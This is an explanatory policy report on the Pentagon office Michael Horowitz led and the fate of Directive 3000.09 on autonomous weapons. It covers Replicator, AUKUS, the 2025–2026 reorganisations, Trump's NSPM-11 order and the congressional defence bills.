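When Gregory Allen asked about Russia and China, Horowitz replied that developing military AI safely is "in everybody's interest" and that nobody wants systems that behave unpredictably or raise the risk of miscalculation. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about compliance, since a military that tests its software out of self-interest does not need outside inspection. But it also makes the Declaration less important, because a military with that incentive would probably test its software anyway.

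The Declaration could add know-how. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the meetings would help less wealthy countries "get ahead of the issue" before they invested in military AI. That help is useful, but it would do little in a crisis between the United States and China, where each government would need some idea of how the other's systems would behave.

### The merger of July 2023

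On 10 July 2023 the Pentagon merged the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office with the Force Development Office, which led OSD Policy's work on the Defense Planning Guidance and the budget. Horowitz led the combined office as a deputy assistant secretary.

He gave CSIS two reasons for the change. The work overlapped, because his staff were spending much of their time on how the future force could use new technology safely, and the department wanted new technology at the centre of its planning rather than "off in the side as a niche area". The new title added force development to his job, and he was also responsible for AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

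The merger mattered because of how the Pentagon builds a budget. The planning guidance comes first. The services then propose programmes and spending, which headquarters reviews and can change before the President sends a budget to Congress. According to Aiyer, the merged office had a role at each stage. It drafted the guidance every year and got the Secretary's approval for it, monitored whether the services complied, and sought changes to the budget on behalf of the under secretary for policy.

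Before the merger, if Horowitz's technology staff concluded, for example, that the Navy needed more uncrewed boats, they had to persuade a separate office to put the boats in the guidance. They had to persuade it again to raise the matter if the Navy left the boats out of its budget. After the merger, both groups worked for Horowitz, so his staff could follow an idea from a strategy paper through to the budget. He still could not order the Navy to buy anything, and the Secretary had the final say on the guidance.

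It is hard to tell from outside whether they moved much money. The guidance is classified, and when Allen asked if the ideas behind Replicator would appear in the next version, Horowitz did not answer directly. Sasha Baker, a former deputy under secretary for policy and Horowitz's direct boss, told Krueger that Horowitz built relationships with the budget, strategy and acquisition staffs, and that systems he had advocated would reach the force over the following years. Baker's account is friendly, but it fits the job that Aiyer describes.

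The office's priorities in 2024 also included biotechnology threats and the barriers to fielding directed-energy weapons. When one office both promotes new weapons and writes the policies for using them, its staff can raise a safety problem before a service has spent much money. But they also have a reason to go easy on a weapon they have championed, so it is important that officials outside OSD Policy must also approve a weapon in a senior review.

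### Replicator and "precise mass"

On 28 August 2023, seven weeks after the merger, Deputy Secretary Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Cheap drones would also force an enemy to choose between letting them through and shooting them down with missiles that cost much more.

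Horowitz defended the plan by arguing that militaries no longer had to choose between precision and mass. Guided missiles are accurate but so expensive that few countries can buy many, while unguided shells are cheap but mostly miss. He said that advances in commercial AI and autonomy, along with the fighting in Ukraine, pointed to a third option of weapons that are both accurate and plentiful, which he called "precise mass."

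Replicator was small compared with Ukraine's drone use. Observers estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones and similar systems a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes to Replicator in fiscal 2023, received another $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. Replicator's purchases included the Switchblade 600, a munition that circles before attacking, as well as surveillance drones and uncrewed boats.

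OSD Policy had a limited part in the initiative, which the Defense Innovation Unit ran under Hicks. Horowitz said his office checked whether the systems fitted a defence strategy centred on China and worked with the rest of the department to identify the most important capabilities.

In January 2024 he said Replicator was on track. DefenseScoop (2025), citing several current and former officials, reported that the Pentagon had delivered only hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). But if the promised "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the Pentagon delivered less than half of what it promised.

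In June 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Congress that the Replicator initiative had made "enormous strides", Responsible Statecraft reported. Its former director, T.S. Allen, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones, according to *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. Supporters argue that the real goal was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, and Horowitz had said in January 2024, before the deadline, that Replicator was "about a process as much as anything else". But the thousands of drones were supposed to show that the process worked, so the shortfall counts against it.

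Most of the blame for the shortfall in the number of drones lies outside OSD Policy, which did not buy or build them. But Horowitz's office was supposed to check whether the chosen systems fit the strategy, and they do not if they can't reach a war with China. The Congressional Research Service asked whether the drones had enough range for the Pacific and could cope with the weather there, and the Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation in July 2024.

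### AUKUS and licence-free trade

AUKUS is best known for the plan to help Australia acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. The partners also work together on advanced technology, and Horowitz's office managed both efforts for the Pentagon.

His favourite example of the technology work was a shared algorithm for hunting submarines. Australia, Britain and the United States all fly the P-8, a patrol aircraft that drops floating sensors called sonobuoys to listen for submarines. The partners were developing software to let each country's P-8s use data from the others' buoys. Because all three already owned the aircraft and the buoys, they mainly needed new software.

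The partners had also tested a swarm of drones together on Salisbury Plain in England in April 2023. That December their defence ministers announced a series of exercises with uncrewed vessels on and under the sea. In another project, each government would run an electronic warfare competition for its own companies so that all three could share the research.

Allen was surprised when Horowitz suggested that sharing software might be easier than sharing traditional weapons. He pointed out that American export rules predate modern machine learning. Companies usually need a licence to send military technology abroad, which is awkward for software that engineers in three countries keep changing. The Australian ambassador had already complained about the "frozen middle" of the Pentagon bureaucracy.

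Congress allowed the three countries to trade in many kinds of defence technology without licences if the secretary of state certified that Australian and British export controls were roughly equivalent to American ones. Horowitz called this "revolutionary" and "the nerdiest possible change". He acknowledged that it depended much more on the State Department than on the Pentagon. The government announced licence-free trade in mid-August 2024, about a week after he left.

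### Departure

Horowitz left on 8 August 2024 to run Perry World House again. The next day a Pentagon spokesperson could not tell DefenseScoop whether the department had chosen a successor, even a temporary one.

Later that month Perry World House asked Horowitz which achievements he was proudest of. He named the Political Declaration, the planning guidance, Replicator and the progress of AUKUS, including the submarine plan and licence-free trade, and said that people at the Pentagon accomplish everything together. This was his own assessment, made a year before Replicator's deadline.

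He also called the Declaration the first international agreement on military uses of AI and autonomy. That is debatable, because the summit in The Hague where the United States launched it also produced a separate non-binding document, the Call to Action. Horowitz and Kahn later wrote that about 60 countries endorsed the Call to Action. He left the rewriting of Directive 3000.09 off his list.

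## What became of the office and its rules after August 2024

The Force Development and Emerging Capabilities office (FDEC), the merged office that Horowitz had led, was still running more than a year after he left, but without a permanent head. Jason Hamm was its acting chief on 29 October 2025, according to *Meet the Team*, an official Department of War staff list. ("Department of War" is a secondary title that President Donald Trump authorised for the Department of Defense in September 2025.) Hamm's superior, Rafael Leonardo, was also temporary, "performing the duties" of the assistant secretary, the post Mara Karlin held when the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office began. Acting officials can keep routine work going, but they probably have less influence when a military service resists them.

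In July 2026 FDEC's web page still showed the post as vacant, with Hamm acting. The Department of Defense page, *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, lists four tasks: writing the Defense Planning Guidance, representing the under secretary for policy in the budget process, assessing risks to the planned force, and advising on requirements and purchasing. None mentions AI, autonomy or any other new technology, although the office's 2024 slides did.

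The text could mean FDEC has gone back to force planning, but it is too weak to show that the office gave up technology policy. It has no date and uses the department's old name, so officials may have written it before September 2025, or even carried it over from the pre-merger Force Development Office.

The Pentagon also reshuffled the senior officials under Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, in a memo of 8 October 2025, according to Inside Defense's *DOD chart mapping policy shop reorganization* (2025). Bertuca and Maher (2025), in *Pentagon's new senior policy leadership shake-up rattles Congress*, reported that senior senators of both parties objected that nobody had told Congress about major changes in responsibilities, including responsibility for AUKUS. Horowitz's office had managed AUKUS for the Pentagon, so if FDEC still had that job in October 2025, it may have lost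 it then. The staff list from three weeks later still includes the office, so it survived at least on paper.

### A single technology chief

The bigger shift of authority took place outside OSD Policy, when the next administration changed the status of CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit. Horowitz had cited both as signs that the Pentagon was getting better at adopting AI.

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran CDAO's predecessor, thought it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters replied that it would put research and fielding under one official.

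In two memos in January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, the department's only chief technology officer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. The magazine reported that Michael would oversee six innovation organisations, including CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit. His authority over the innovation unit appears to conflict with a law Congress passed for fiscal 2024, which requires the unit's director to report to the Secretary "without intervening authority". Senior officials had reportedly complained that the unit lost influence when it reported through the research office.

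There is a reasonable case for the change. Mike Brown, the innovation unit's former director, told the magazine that the Pentagon had let "1,000 flowers bloom, and it became confusing". Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, liked the strategy's treatment of AI as something many systems need, "like electricity", a comparison Horowitz had made in 2018. But Clark also noticed that the strategy did not discuss how the military would check that an AI tool's results were accurate enough to act on.

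Neither memo is known to have moved the planning guidance or the autonomous weapons reviews out of OSD Policy. But the memos strengthened Michael's position in those reviews, where he is one of the three officials who approve a weapon before formal development, though he still cannot approve one alone. He now also supervises the organisations that promote new technology, and CDAO, which writes the guidance on testing AI in weapons. Horowitz's merged office had a similar but smaller conflict of interest.

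Hegseth's AI strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "responsible". Horowitz had used the word for safety work, testing and thinking through ethical questions. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, the strategy specified that Responsible AI should use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This concerns the supplier's terms of use, not whether the software works. The department's older ethical principles remain part of its approach, so the new meaning adds to the old one.

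The department had few people to apply either meaning. It had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use had three of its ten authorised posts filled that month. GAO recommended that CDAO address its staffing needs and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum where officials are supposed to settle problems with responsible AI.

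The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to prepare for advanced AI and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman lead the committee. Its members include relevant under secretaries, so OSD Policy may have a seat, but it does not lead the work, which closely resembles what Colin Kahl created the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to do.

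On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed the most ambitious reorganisation so far, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team building it answers directly to Hegseth. The team planned to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026, send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

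Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity gives some reason to take this plan seriously, because a command with its own career paths would address the organisational side of adoption. But Congress must authorise a new unified command. Without that authorisation, according to the team's memo, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has, which would presumably create a weaker command.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

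On 5 June 2026 Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to have it reviewed every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security.

The administration argues that earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals kept fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can spare civilians by making operations more precise. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) places responsibility for failures in a chain of command that runs from the American people through the President to the soldier. On this view, commanders' accountability is the main safeguard.

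Trump did not order the Pentagon to drop the senior review. The update must be consistent with a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and with one requiring AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and rigorously tested. Officials could cite the first policy to cut the review or the second to keep it. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", which is central to the directive. It also treats the directive as a policy on AI, although the directive covers weapons without AI too.

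The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. By early December, neither a new version nor any statement that the Pentagon was late had become public. The Department of Defense cleared the 2023 version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, for public release, according to its first page, so a finished replacement would probably have attracted some attention. However, officials could have restricted the new version, and Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

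If the 2023 text is still in force, its senior review and exemptions are unchanged, and the services must still address their requests to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, a job that no longer exists.

Much of the memorandum concerns the companies that supply AI. Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can switch off, weaken or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the new policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* linked these rules to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Horowitz expected the rules on suppliers to get most of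 the attention, according to Puresource News.

The dispute matters for Directive 3000.09 because a supplier that refuses to sell its software for autonomous weapons acts as a check from outside the government. If the Pentagon removes that check, its own rules on testing and approval become more important.

### Friendly fire and targeting software

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead autonomous weapons to kill American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in countries that host American forces. A host government might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. That possibility gives an enemy a reason to tamper with a hastily fielded weapon to cause such deaths.

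The last point is the letter's most original, and it weakens the argument that commanders' own interest in reliable weapons will keep standards high. A weapon can pass every ordinary reliability test and still be easy for a clever enemy to fool. The 2023 directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, but these are slow and expensive, so a department in a hurry may be tempted to cut them first.

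Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. One was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organisation, had any staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* the following week.

A defence official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive has no such requirement, and Horowitz had spent years trying to correct this mistake. If the department misdescribes its own rule while rewriting it, outsiders will have trouble judging whether a new version is stricter or looser.

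Gallego also asked about software that recommends targets. Such software is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because a person still decides to attack, but it can matter a great deal in war. NOTUS cited reports that Claude had helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran. Early in that war, the United States hit a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because out-of-date data labelled it a military site.

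CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should count software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would close a gap, since an operator who approves a long list of targets may add little judgment. But it would bring far more software into an already cumbersome review. The department would need more testers, and would probably have to reserve the full review for software that leaves people the least time to check its choices.

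### The defence bills

Members of Congress have tried to put some of the directive into law through the annual defence authorisation bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the main text. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and was not trying to stop it.

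The draft would write the existing review process into law, along with standards for testing. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help engineers on one programme learn from accidents on another. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI in choosing nuclear targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would be legally required to make sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it with far fewer people to do this additional work.

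The Pentagon can now change the rules by rewriting a directive whenever it likes, but under this draft it would need Congress to change the law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* suggested that Congress instead pass the revised autonomy rules into law once the Pentagon issues them. That would keep the law up to date, but it would also make permanent whatever the administration writes, including any weakening of the review.

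The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill late on 4 June, the evening before Trump signed the memorandum, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The committee could not have been responding to his order. The bill, H.R. 8800, then moved towards debate by the full House. The committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists amendments for that debate.

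The House and Senate do not seem to have agreed on a final authorisation act by November 2026. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the defence spending bill that month, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. The Senate bill's rules on autonomous weapons may therefore change or be dropped before a final version reaches the President.

### Horowitz on the rules he helped write

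Horowitz has been fairly relaxed about the rewriting of his directive. He told NOTUS in June 2026 that his office had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technologies, and that possible changes worried him less because he trusted the military to put reliability first. This fits his earlier argument that commanders won't trust an unpredictable weapon.

Horowitz is not a neutral judge, because he is defending his own work and has an advisory role at WestExec, a Washington consulting firm. But he did not attack the Trump administration for reopening the directive, which would have been an easy way to protect his record.

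His trust in the military is reasonable to the extent that commanders want reliable weapons, but it is less convincing as a claim that they will get them. Commanders depend on others to test the weapons, and the unfilled posts and the proposed cut to the test office suggest that the Pentagon may not have enough people to do so.

Horowitz wants Congress to act on one point. He told NOTUS that a law protecting "the centrality of the human in making the decision about the use of force" could make a difference. This is consistent with his having deliberately kept "human in the loop" out of the directive, because a person can decide to use force without approving every shot.

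The Senate committee's draft may require more than that, because an operator would need some way to intervene or stop a weapon. Unless Congress wrote an exception, a strict reading could rule out a weapon Horowitz gives as an example of an acceptable one, the air-to-air missile that cannot be called back.
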